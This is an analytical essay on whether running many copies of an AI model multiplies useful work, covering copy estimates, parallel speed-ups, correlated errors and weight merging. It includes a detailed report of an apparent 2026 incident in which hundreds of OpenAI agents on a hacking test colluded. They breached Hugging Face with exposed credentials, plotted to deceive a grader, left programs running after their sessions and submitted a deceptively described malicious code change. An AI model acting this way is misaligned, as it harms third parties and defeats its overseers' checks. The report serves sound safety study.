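In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2025) counts only AI systems with observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence. He projects how many people will adopt particular uses of these systems, and separately looks at trends in chip production and efficiency. He estimates that hundreds of millions could exist by 2050, but says this could be off by several orders of magnitude. An AI agent that handles invoices may have little or no personality, so the total number of agents running could be far higher than his estimate.

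| Estimate | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Human-level copies running for a year on the computing power that trained them | About 300 million |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Human-equivalent workers on OpenAI's hardware, for tasks GPT-5 can do | 7 million (400,000 to about 300 million) |
| AI 2027 | Superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, on 6% of one company's computing power in 2027 | About 1 million |
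| Shiller, 2025 | Systems with agency, personality and intelligence by 2050 | Hundreds of millions |
| Li and Bye, 2026 | Agents at once on the world's chips shipped through 2027, leading models | 33 to 171 million |
| Li and Bye, 2026 | The same, on a cheaper model | 1.9 billion |

Estimates for the same hardware depend heavily on what counts as one worker. Some researchers divide the available computing power by an estimate for the human brain, often 10^15 FLOP per second. Epoch AI applied this method to OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day and got about 100,000 workers. It describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, although its median of 7 million is only 70 times larger.

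The gap arises because a language model does far less arithmetic than the brain is estimated to do. At 380 words a minute, GPT-5 would produce about eight tokens a second, using roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations, which is 200 to 1,200 times less than the estimate for the brain. The brain estimate may be too high, GPT-5 may really do much less processing per word than a person does, or both. The number of workers also depends on which human activity is used for comparison. If Epoch AI had counted only the words a person types, at perhaps 50 a minute, it would have found more than seven times as many workers.

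Token counts can also exaggerate how much work AI systems do. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that agents on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, used 7.3 trillion tokens in the latest figures, compared with 1.4 trillion for human users. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from text the system had already processed and stored. An agent that takes 50 steps may reread its instructions 50 times, which adds little to the work it completes.

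Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a company that needed only this year's level of performance could in principle run 13 times as many agents on the same budget next year. The number of agents that a fixed set of chips could run would probably rise more slowly, because prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or sellers accept less profit.

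If a model needs ten times as many tokens to reach a human standard, the same hardware supports a tenth as many human-equivalent workers. In *AI's memory boom faces a costly reality check*, Lee cites research in which the same model's token use on the same problem varied 30-fold, and the model could not predict beforehand how many tokens it would use. He also describes experiments with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at KAIST, a South Korean university, in which an agent that kept reviewing and revising its answers used 136.5 times the energy of an ordinary chatbot reply.

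The number of copies running also depends on demand for their work. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold each year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The companies could therefore have capacity for many more agents than customers will pay for.

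### Dividing one job

A thousand instances can answer a thousand customers in about the time that one instance takes to answer one. For separate tasks like these, doubling the number of copies doubles the output. A single large job usually has some parts that must happen in order, and extra workers cannot shorten them. Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible gain. If a fraction f of the work divides perfectly among N instances, then

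speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / N)

Suppose one instance would need 100 hours to write a large program. Designing it and putting the finished parts together takes five hours, and the other 95 hours of work can be split perfectly among instances. With 1,000 instances, the 95 hours shrink to about six minutes, but the five hours remain. The job then takes 5.1 hours, a speed-up of 19.6 times, and no number of extra instances could raise that to 20.

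| Instances | 95% of the work divides | 99% divides | 99.9% divides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 times as fast | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 91 | 500 |
| No limit | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |

The bottom row shows how much the speedup depends on the small part of the work that can't be divided among instances. Cutting that part from 5% to 1% speeds up a team of 1,000 more than adding another million instances would. Faster instances also help, because they shorten every part of the job. If each of the 1,000 instances worked ten times as fast, the program would finish in about half an hour, 196 times as fast as one instance working at the original speed.

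Amdahl's law leaves out the time workers spend keeping each other informed. Suppose one instance coordinates the job and needs a minute to read each worker's report. A team of ten then takes 14.7 hours. A team of about 75 is the fastest, at 7.5 hours, while a team of 1,000 takes almost 22 hours, most of it spent reading reports.

A hierarchy would bring the time back down. With 32 group leaders who each read about 31 reports and send a summary to the top, 1,000 instances could finish in a little over six hours. This works only if the summaries keep everything that matters, which is also a difficulty for human organisations. Copies can pass text to one another much faster than people can, but each copy still has to process what it receives.

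### Many attempts at the same problem

Copies can also help with a problem that does not divide at all, by each trying to solve the whole of it. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and more than 99% in 500. Repeated attempts therefore let its owner solve problems the model would usually fail to solve in one try, even though the model is no more intelligent. The attempts can run at the same time, so repeating them adds little delay.

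Someone then has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. In some fields a computer can do this reliably, for example by running a program's tests or checking a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language. In other fields a wrong answer may look as good as a right one. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time, and the check accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers will be wrong, however many attempts the model makes. If the check accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers, about 9% of the accepted answers will be wrong.

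Taking the most common answer among the copies avoids the need for a separate check. But if a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, adding copies makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

The formula also assumes that every attempt has an independent chance of success. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain may be much smaller. If a model succeeds 2% of the time on half of a set of problems and never on the rest, its average success rate is 1%. Putting that average into the formula would suggest that 1,000 attempts at each problem solve almost all of them, when they would actually solve only about half.

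The KAIST experiments that Lee describes suggest that several simultaneous attempts can get better results with less energy than one long attempt. When the agent explored multiple solutions at once, it used less than half the energy it needed for repeated revision, and accuracy rose from 67% to 82%. The result comes from one fairly old model, and a system that was better at spotting its own mistakes might gain more from revision.

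### What large groups have added so far

OpenAI has announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after about 10,000 agents worked at the same time for 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent running without a break. But the announcement alone does not show how much the number of agents mattered. To know that, OpenAI would have to run the same model on the same problem with 100 or 1,000 agents and compare the results.

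Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, makes a similar point and argues that large groups add less than many people assume. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems sooner. What he doubts is that they can solve much harder problems. To explain how quickly the gains might shrink, he uses power laws, in which output grows as N^a for some exponent a. Doubling the output then takes 2^(1/a) times as many agents:

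- With an exponent of 1, it takes twice as many.
- With 0.5, it takes four times as many.
- With 0.2, it takes 32 times as many.
- With 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many.

Returns can also be logarithmic, which is weaker still. Each tenfold increase in agents then brings the same gain, so going from 100,000 agents to a million would help no more than going from one to ten. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on large teams shows logarithmic returns or worse, with performance reaching a ceiling in some results. He also says there is less experimental data than he would like, and that better ways of dividing work could improve returns.

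In one of his examples, from OpenAI's own research, token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If a power law connected those two numbers, its exponent would be about 0.1. However, counting experiments may miss much of what the tokens achieved, since some may have gone into planning or checking, and the experiments may have become larger or better. AI experiments also need their own chips, so OpenAI may have run out of computing power for experiments before it ran out of agents to design them.

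### Millions of researchers

The value of running many copies matters most in research, because many forecasts assume that enormous numbers of AI systems will do AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can fully automate this research, developers will be able to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today, and predicts that AI progress will become much faster as a result.

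How much faster research goes with more copies depends on what one assumes about extra researchers. Naam describes an illustrative model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling the effective amount of research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Both figures are model inputs that nobody has yet observed in very large teams of AI agents.

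Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research might scale differently from other work. A country that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many cars, because it can repeat what it was already doing. If two research teams do the same work, they make the same discovery twice, and the second discovery adds almost nothing. To get more from a million researchers than from a thousand, somebody has to find enough different useful things for them to do and combine the results. AI systems might become good at organising research in this way.

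Computing power may set another limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula that economists use for two inputs that partly replace each other. With equal weight on research labour L and computing power K, each measured relative to today, it becomes

pace of progress = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ describes how easily labour and computing power can substitute for each other. When it is negative, labour can never fully make up for a shortage of computing power. If K stays fixed while the number of researchers grows without limit, the L term shrinks to zero and the pace approaches 2^(1/|ρ|) times today's. For ρ = −0.2 this is 2^5, or 32, close to the limit of about 30 that Forethought gives for the same value.

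Small changes in ρ make a large difference. Unlimited researchers could speed up progress only fourfold if ρ is −0.5, but about a thousandfold if it is −0.1. A forecaster who accepts the formula but is unsure of ρ therefore knows very little about how much a million AI researchers would achieve. Even a 30-fold gain would mean a month's progress in a day.

Some recent evidence suggests large gains. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a METR report on Anthropic, whose research sped up in late 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. The report relies on Anthropic's private data and its own measure of AI ability, so outsiders cannot easily check it. It also does not show how much of the gain came from running more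 copies and how much from better models.

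## Do copies of one model share goals and mistakes?

A million AI researchers would achieve little if each worked only for itself, or if all of them made the same error. Copies of one model might cooperate better than people because they have so much in common, but this similarity might also lead them to make the same mistakes.

### The free-rider problem

Human groups often fail to get things that every member wants. Sotala explains this with Mancur Olson's 1965 work on public goods, which are benefits that a group cannot effectively deny to any of its members. One member's contribution makes almost no difference to the result, so a selfish member does better by leaving the work to others.

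Suppose each member of a group of 1,000 can pay $10 towards a shared project, and each payment produces $1,000 of benefit, divided equally. Each member gets back only $1 from their own payment. If everyone pays, each member gains $990, but anyone who keeps the money while the others pay gains $999. If everyone keeps the money, nobody gains. In a group of five, each member would get back $200 from their own payment, so even a selfish member would pay. Olson's theory implies that small groups often have an advantage over large ones for this reason.

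In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom suggests that digital minds could avoid the problem by forming a "copy clan", a group of identical or almost identical programs with a common goal. He thinks it is nearly impossible for everyone in a large human group to share exactly the same purpose, at least until drugs or genetic selection can make people docile. A member of a copy clan would care about the whole $1,000, whoever received it, so it would pay the $10 without a contract or the threat of a penalty.

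Sotala adds that designers could build minds with no self-interest, especially if many copies existed and losing one did not threaten their purpose. He also expects copies to misunderstand one another less, because they would connect words to ideas in similar ways.

Bostrom defines a copy clan as a group of copies with a common goal, so it follows almost automatically that they would cooperate. But copies of a mind might not share a goal, in which case they wouldn't be a copy clan.

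### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how such a group could arise among emulations (another name for uploads). It defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each willing to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. This mostly means accepting deletion when an owner replaces a tired copy with a rested one or keeps only the best of many experimental versions. Emulations that cared about their own survival would instead want to escape.

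Shulman gives several reasons why a mind might consent to being deleted. Some people believe that a person survives if someone in the future has enough of the right mental connections to her, which philosophers call psychological continuity. On some versions of this view, deleting an emulation and restarting last night's copy is no worse than waking up with no memory of a night out. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about Derek Parfit's teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

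The survey asked only about someone's successor and, as Shulman points out, not about "copy-siblings", which come from the same original and may exist at the same time. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) leaves open whether an exact copy would be a new person or another instance of the same one. A mind could accept deletion without believing that it survives in its copies. Shulman compares such a mind to a soldier who is willing to die for her country, and who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

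He expects competition to favour minds of this kind. If anyone can copy a skilled worker, employers will keep making copies until wages fall to the cost of the hardware. Even a modestly more productive group can then outbid the others for computers, and emulations that refuse deletion can no longer afford to run. A superorganism could also protect its inventions without patents, because its members would agree not to make too many copies of themselves.

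Shulman's most extreme example is a war between a power made up of superorganisms and one made up of self-interested individuals. Either could destroy the other by attacking first, but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Each self-interested individual would therefore face a 90% chance of death. The superorganisms could replace their lost members as they built new hardware, so they would be more willing to attack. But superorganisms' members would also be willing to be reset, which could help keep the peace. Rival powers could form joint inspection teams and regularly return the inspectors to a saved state so that they could not carry secrets home.

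The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Shulman draws on, replied at length in *Shulman On Superorgs* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He described the paper as another argument for a belief he attributed to its publisher, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

Shulman accepts that copies may develop different values as they have different experiences. He proposes replacing each copy after a limited time with a fresh one, made from a saved version whose loyalties have been tested. But the fresh copy lacks whatever the old one learned on the job. Saving a new version of the old copy would preserve that knowledge along with any change in values, so the new version would have to be tested again.

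### The same mind with a different "me"

Copying a mind also copies any selfishness in it. If a mind wants above all to stay alive, each copy will want *itself* to stay alive. If there is only enough hardware for one, the copies are rivals despite their similarity.

Shulman considers someone who cares about her own future copies but not about copy-siblings, the other copies made from the same original. If she makes two copies and cares equally about both, she would prefer them to care about each other. Copying alone will not make them do so, which gives her a reason to change her motives before she copies herself. Sotala allows that uploads might cooperate no better than people do now. In that case, copying could leave them worse off, with very low wages and no way to pool their wealth.

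An instance of a language model gets much of its purpose from the text in its context window. If a buyer and a seller each use the same model to negotiate the price of a house, the two instances have identical weights but opposite aims. Even instances with the same instructions can diverge as they read different documents and get different results. Instances of one model do share dispositions, such as a readiness to help or a habit of persisting with a hard task, and these may lead them to cooperate in one setting and conflict in another.

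### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, all copies of the same AI model, cooperated without permission in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, six days on its premises to investigate. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

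The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets accidentally cannot be broken into through the intended weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some of which could run for days. It meant to isolate them from one another, but they all got software from the same internal store, where they could notice traces of other agents' activity.

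On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message in the store asking for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it.

At least about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model, which OpenAI described as highly persistent. Most or all of the others were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. For the test, OpenAI had switched off Sol's usual filters against hacking.

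Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they expected a grader to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they began a large research effort to deceive the grader.

An agent with enough budget left to keep working for a long time became the main organiser. The agent that had started the board had the same task and passed on its notes. While the organiser was active, it gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the organiser. The agents also developed rules for managing shared equipment, under which one agent could own a piece of work and others could ask for a pause or veto a plan.

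On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next morning it found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it and 21 as aiming to help other agents, and it could assign an agent more than one motive.

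The attack faded after many agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, including all 11 identified in the analysis as main coordinators. Nobody has explained why, though the investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. By then, nobody on the board had found a general way to deceive the grader.

### Did the agents behave like a copy clan?

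The agents that Wijk and colleagues studied shared goals in some ways. The researchers noticed no free-riding, and most agents passed on discoveries that didn't clearly help with their own tasks. Agents also often understood very short messages at once. The researchers think this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models doing similar work. This fits Sotala's prediction about communication between copies.

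Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to help the group. An agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it normally could not find out how the grader worked. Several agents therefore left programs running that would report to the board after they stopped, and one of these programs revealed part of the command that started the grader. If such a program had malfunctioned, the agent that left it could have failed its task. The agents could not use this evidence themselves because it arrived only after they had stopped.

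Some of the agents hesitated to make these sacrifices, which Shulman's superorganisms would have made willingly. One agent promised to run an experiment that was likely to ruin its own task, then tried to delay it by two hours. After another agent pressed it to keep its word, it apparently decided to go ahead. The agent that first proposed the reporting programs removed its own program a few minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk too high.

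The volunteers may also have given up less than it seems. Many had little budget left, or expected the grader to fail them anyway because they had already seen the flag. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A selfish agent in that position would also have had little to lose.

The agents sometimes got in each other's way. One overwrote another's work despite a request to wait, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. Even agents with exactly the same goal might need signatures to avoid confusion, but one agent also worried that another might be malicious.

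It is hard to tell how much of the cooperation came from sharing the same weights. The agents had similar tasks, and a way to fool the grader would have helped all of them. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had sometimes been trained to collaborate with other agents, and the agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. Two different models also worked together. A fairer test would put agents from unrelated models in the same situation and check whether they helped one another as much.

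A model's behavior can also change greatly without any change to its weights. Defense One (2026) quotes a company statement that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the software and standing instructions used in the public version of ChatGPT. This is the company's own figure for how large the effect can be, so the effect may be smaller in other situations.

### The 500 that did not join

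About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board took no part in the attack, but most of them probably did not refuse to. Wijk and colleagues looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that more than 90% quickly joined, leaving at most 53 that did not.

At least 447 of the 500 therefore came from outside this group. Some early users of the board had short runs and may have finished before the attack started, and others arrived as it was fading. The investigators do not say how many had a real chance to join.

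They describe only one agent that decided not to take part at all, because it recognised the activity as malicious. Others set narrower limits. One avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher and ask for access to data, and the agent that proposed it obeyed.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and decided to continue. No agent tried to warn a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered it.

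The hundreds of agents that joined did not decide independently. They had similar training, and because they were reading the same messages, those that arrived after the attack began could see that the others had already accepted it. However, most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never used the board. Those that did had often received an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat, so their 90% rate may not apply to the rest.

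The investigators had to rely heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They warn that these systems made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account.

### One mistake, 1,200 agents

The agents spent days trying to deceive a grader that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so any agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it had worked out within hours of the board's creation.

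The agents got this belief from a reasonable source, the published paper about ExploitGym. They drew the same conclusion from it and repeated it to new arrivals. The agent that started the board passed it on to the main organiser as an established fact. Any agent that submitted its flag stopped running before it could tell the others its score, so they had no easy way to discover the mistake.

The agents did better when they could check a claim. Some of their machines occasionally restarted, and an early theory was that they were running out of memory. The agents dropped it after many of them reported restarts on machines with plenty of memory free. When one agent predicted the time of the next wave of restarts and nothing happened, others quickly rejected its theory. The agents had the same weights but still corrected one another once they had new evidence.

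### How many opinions are 1,000 copies worth?

Suppose n instances each estimate the same quantity, and their average is the final answer. Each estimate's error has variance σ², which measures how widely the errors spread. The correlation between any two errors is ρ. If ρ is 0, one instance's error gives no information about another's. If ρ is 1, all the instances make the same error.

The variance of the average error is the sum of the n separate variances and the n(n − 1) terms for pairs of instances, divided by n²:

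variance of the average = (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be equally accurate:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 instances and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent answers is 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3. A thousand copies are then about as informative as three independent experts who are each as good as one copy.

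| Instances | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

As the number of copies (n) grows, the effective number of independent opinions approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between copies. A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in a small group, but it limits a million copies to the value of about 100 independent opinions.

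Each copy's error has a part that all the copies share and a part of its own. Averaging the copies' answers removes only the second part. If a typical error is 10 units and the correlation between copies' errors (ρ) is 0.3, the shared part is about 5.5 units, and the average of a million copies will still typically be wrong by that much.

The formula applies when copies answer the same question, but not when they do separate tasks or when a reliable test can identify a correct answer. The correlation also varies between tasks. For example, copies may make unrelated slips in arithmetic but all repeat the same false claim from their training data.

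### Errors that different models share

Three papers from 2025 suggest that separate models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that larger and more accurate models have highly correlated errors even when different companies made them. *Great Models Think Alike* also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. When one model judged the work of others, it tended to give higher scores to models that resembled it. *Artificial Hivemind* found that, on open-ended requests with many good answers, individual models repeated themselves and different models often produced very similar responses.

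The Hugging Face investigators had a related problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study transcripts from Sol and the internal research model. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another instance of Sol to review the case, it replied that the first instance might have overstated the concern. In this one example, a second opinion from the same model made the error worse.

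### What varied prompts and mixed models recover

Different prompts can make instances consider different evidence or look for different faults. If this reduced the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2, any number of copies would be equivalent to at most 5 independent opinions, up from 3.3. Wijk and colleagues got somewhat better analysis from Sol by changing their prompts, but they still believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. A prompt also cannot supply knowledge that is missing from both the model and the text.

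Copies with different jobs may still leave the same assumption unquestioned. The main organiser on the message board assigned some workers to replace the target programs, others to alter the records of their work and others to tamper with the grading. It had chosen all of these methods to get past a check that OpenAI had never set up.

Using several models can help more, provided that their errors differ. Suppose an operator divides N instances equally among several equally accurate models, with m instances of each. If ρ₁ is the correlation between copies of one model and ρ₂ the correlation between different models, then

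effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ + (N − m)ρ₂)

For 1,000 instances divided among five models, with ρ₁ at 0.3, the result depends heavily on ρ₂:

- If different models make unrelated errors, the group is worth about 16 independent opinions.
- With a correlation of 0.1 between models, it is worth about 7.
- With 0.2, it is worth 4.5.
- With 0.3, it is worth 3.3, the same as 1,000 copies of one model.

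These correlations are only illustrations, but they show why the 2025 findings matter. If the best models increasingly make the same mistakes, an operator gains less by combining them. Weaker models may make errors that are more unusual, but they also make more errors overall, so adding them can make the average worse. Models from one company may be especially similar, since they often share training data and methods. Both models on the message board came from OpenAI, and having a second model there did not correct the belief about the grader.

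A direct test can be more useful than further opinions of any kind. If one agent had been able to submit its flag, see its score and post the result, the others would have had good evidence that the check did not exist.

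## Can copies pool what each of them learns?

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the same weights, yet when one discovered something, it had to write a message for the others to read, much as people do. Neural networks can also share what they learn in training another way, because that learning is stored as changes to their weights, which computers can exchange directly.

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says this difference convinced him that AI could soon surpass people.

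### Mortal computation

A digital program runs the same way on any suitable machine, but this requires precisely made parts and a lot of energy. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton describes a low-power analog alternative that learns to exploit the quirks of its own hardware. He calls this mortal computation, because the learned knowledge is lost when the hardware dies.

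Geoffrey Hinton estimates that a neuron needs about 256 times fewer bit operations per multiplication than a digital chip, because it multiplies a voltage by a conductance in a single physical step, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of one of his lectures. The trade-off is that the strengths of a brain's connections are useful only in that brain. Hinton told Radical Ventures, an investment firm, that uploading a person's knowledge would also require all the wiring, its time delays, the exact behaviour of every neuron and even the chemicals in the local blood supply.

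A mortal computer can still pass on its knowledge if a younger one learns to imitate its outputs. Hinton sees human education as an example and calls it "a slow and painful process". Identical digital networks can instead train on thousands of different datasets and average their weight changes, so each benefits from what all the others learned.

### What the trillion bits measure

In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton said that a sentence carries "maybe 100 bits" and that people are lucky to exchange about 10 bits a second. A bit is enough information to choose between two equally likely options. He said digital copies exchange "trillions of bits a second", which makes them "billions of times better" at sharing information, though his figures give a ratio of at least 100 billion. In another lecture, summarised by Stellar Moments, he compared a billion bits with the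 100 in a sentence, a ratio of ten million.

The figures vary because they depend on the size of the network. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton as saying that copies with a trillion connections will exchange "of the order of a trillion bits", or about one bit per connection. At that rate, a network twice as large would exchange twice as many bits, whether or not it had learned more.

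The message a copy sends can be much larger than the knowledge it contains. Hinton also estimates that text carries about 6 bits of information per word, so a book of 100,000 words holds about 600,000 bits. If 10,000 copies each read a different book, they read 6 billion bits in total. Each copy would send the others a trillion bits, more than 160 times as much, so most of those bits cannot be new knowledge.

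People may also get more than 100 bits from a sentence, since they combine it with what they already know. The five-word message "The grader does not exist" would have saved the agents on the board days of work.

Averaging the updates from many copies lets a network learn from far more text than any person could read. Developers can train a network on trillions of tokens in months because many machines process different parts of the training set at once.

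### How copies learn together during training

The method that Hinton describes is how developers ordinarily train large models. Each machine holds the same weights, θ, and receives its own batch of text. It predicts the text, measures its error and calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The machines then average their gradients, and all of them apply the same update:

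new θ = θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

where g₁ to g_K are the gradients from K machines and η is the size of the step. Because the average of the gradients is also the gradient of the average error, K machines make the same change that one machine would make after reading all K batches. All the copies then have identical weights again and start on the next batch.

Hinton compares copies that pool what they learn to a thousand students who each take a different university course and share weights, so that after a few years they all know the content of every course. In ordinary training, the students would have to share after every few pages, so they would never specialize in separate subjects, such as history and chemistry, before combining what they had learned.

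Adding copies also brings diminishing returns. A gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction, and averaging reduces the noise, but once the noise is small, more averaging hardly helps. McCandlish and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found that a simple formula describes this fairly well:

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + B* / B)

B is the amount of data per step, and B* is a critical amount that depends on the task and the stage of training. Suppose B* is the amount of data 1,000 copies can process in one step. Training then takes twice the minimum number of steps with 1,000 copies and 1.1 times the minimum with 10,000. Ten times as many copies therefore save only 45% of the steps and use 5.5 times as much computing in total.

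### Training with less contact

Frequent averaging needs very fast connections. Sending a trillion 16-bit weights over a one-gigabit-per-second link would take almost four and a half hours. Training has many thousands of steps, so developers usually put the machines close together and connect them with special networks.

Much of this traffic is unnecessary. *Deep Gradient Compression* (2017) reported that 99.9% of the gradient data exchanged in ordinary distributed training was redundant. DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, reduces how often the machines communicate. Every worker (a machine or group of machines) starts from the same weights and trains alone on its own data for several hundred steps, then sends the total change in its weights. The system averages these changes, applies the average as one large gradient, and sends the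 updated weights back to every worker. With eight workers and models of up to 400 million weights, DiLoCo did as well as fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less.

A 2025 successor, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges part of the weights at a time while training continues, so the network never has to carry them all at once. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) focuses on keeping a training run going when some of its machines fail. To shrink the messages, *LoRDO* (2026) combines infrequent communication with low-rank updates, which replace a large table of numbers with two much smaller ones. *LACCO* (2026) overlaps communication with computation to hide the delay.

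DiLoCo is closer to Hinton's picture than ordinary training is, because for a few hundred steps each copy learns something the others have not. But the copies' weights also diverge during those steps, and averaging them works only while they remain similar enough.

### Merging models after training

Developers often train several versions of one model for different purposes, such as law and programming. Merging combines the weights of the finished versions into one model. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and τ for the change that each version's extra training made,

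merged weights = θ₀ + λ × (τ_law + τ_programming)

where developers choose the scaling factor λ by trial. With λ = ½, the result is a plain average. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) called these changes task vectors and showed that adding them could give one model several skills, while subtracting one could weaken an unwanted behaviour.

This works best when the changes are small, because a network's output then changes roughly in proportion to the change in its weights. The effects of two changes therefore add up, unless they push the same weights in opposite directions.

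Averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually fails, even when the networks have learned the same thing. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs and two internal units. Unit 1 takes the first input and adds it to the output, while unit 2 takes the second input and subtracts it. A second network does the same calculation with the units swapped. In the averaged network, each unit takes half of each input and multiplies the sum by zero, because the output weights of +1 and −1 cancel. The averaged network therefore always outputs zero.

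Two networks that start from different random weights are unlikely to arrange their units in the same order, since even a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) presented ways to reorder one network's units to match another's before averaging the two. This worked for some image classifiers, but not for every design or size. Copies with a common origin avoid the problem because their units already match. In experiments by Frankle and colleagues (2020), networks that shared only an early part of their training could then train separately and still be averaged into a network that performed well. Their shared training provided the standard format that Bostrom said memory sharing would need.

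Merging models can improve them substantially. *Model Soups* (2022) averaged the weights of image models fine-tuned on the same task with different settings. The result was often more accurate than the best single model and took no more compute to run. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) merged up to eight specialist language models, each with 1 billion to 64 billion weights. Merging worked better with larger models and stronger starting points, and the merged models often did better on unfamiliar tasks than a model trained on all eight specialties together.

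However, a merged model tends to do worse in each specialty than the model trained for it. If law training raises a weight by 0.4 and programming training lowers it by 0.4, the changes cancel out in the merged model. TIES-Merging, introduced in 2023, drops the smallest changes and then, for each weight, keeps either the increases or the decreases, whichever add up to more. This reduces the conflict by discarding part of what some of the models learned.

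### Learning from another model's output

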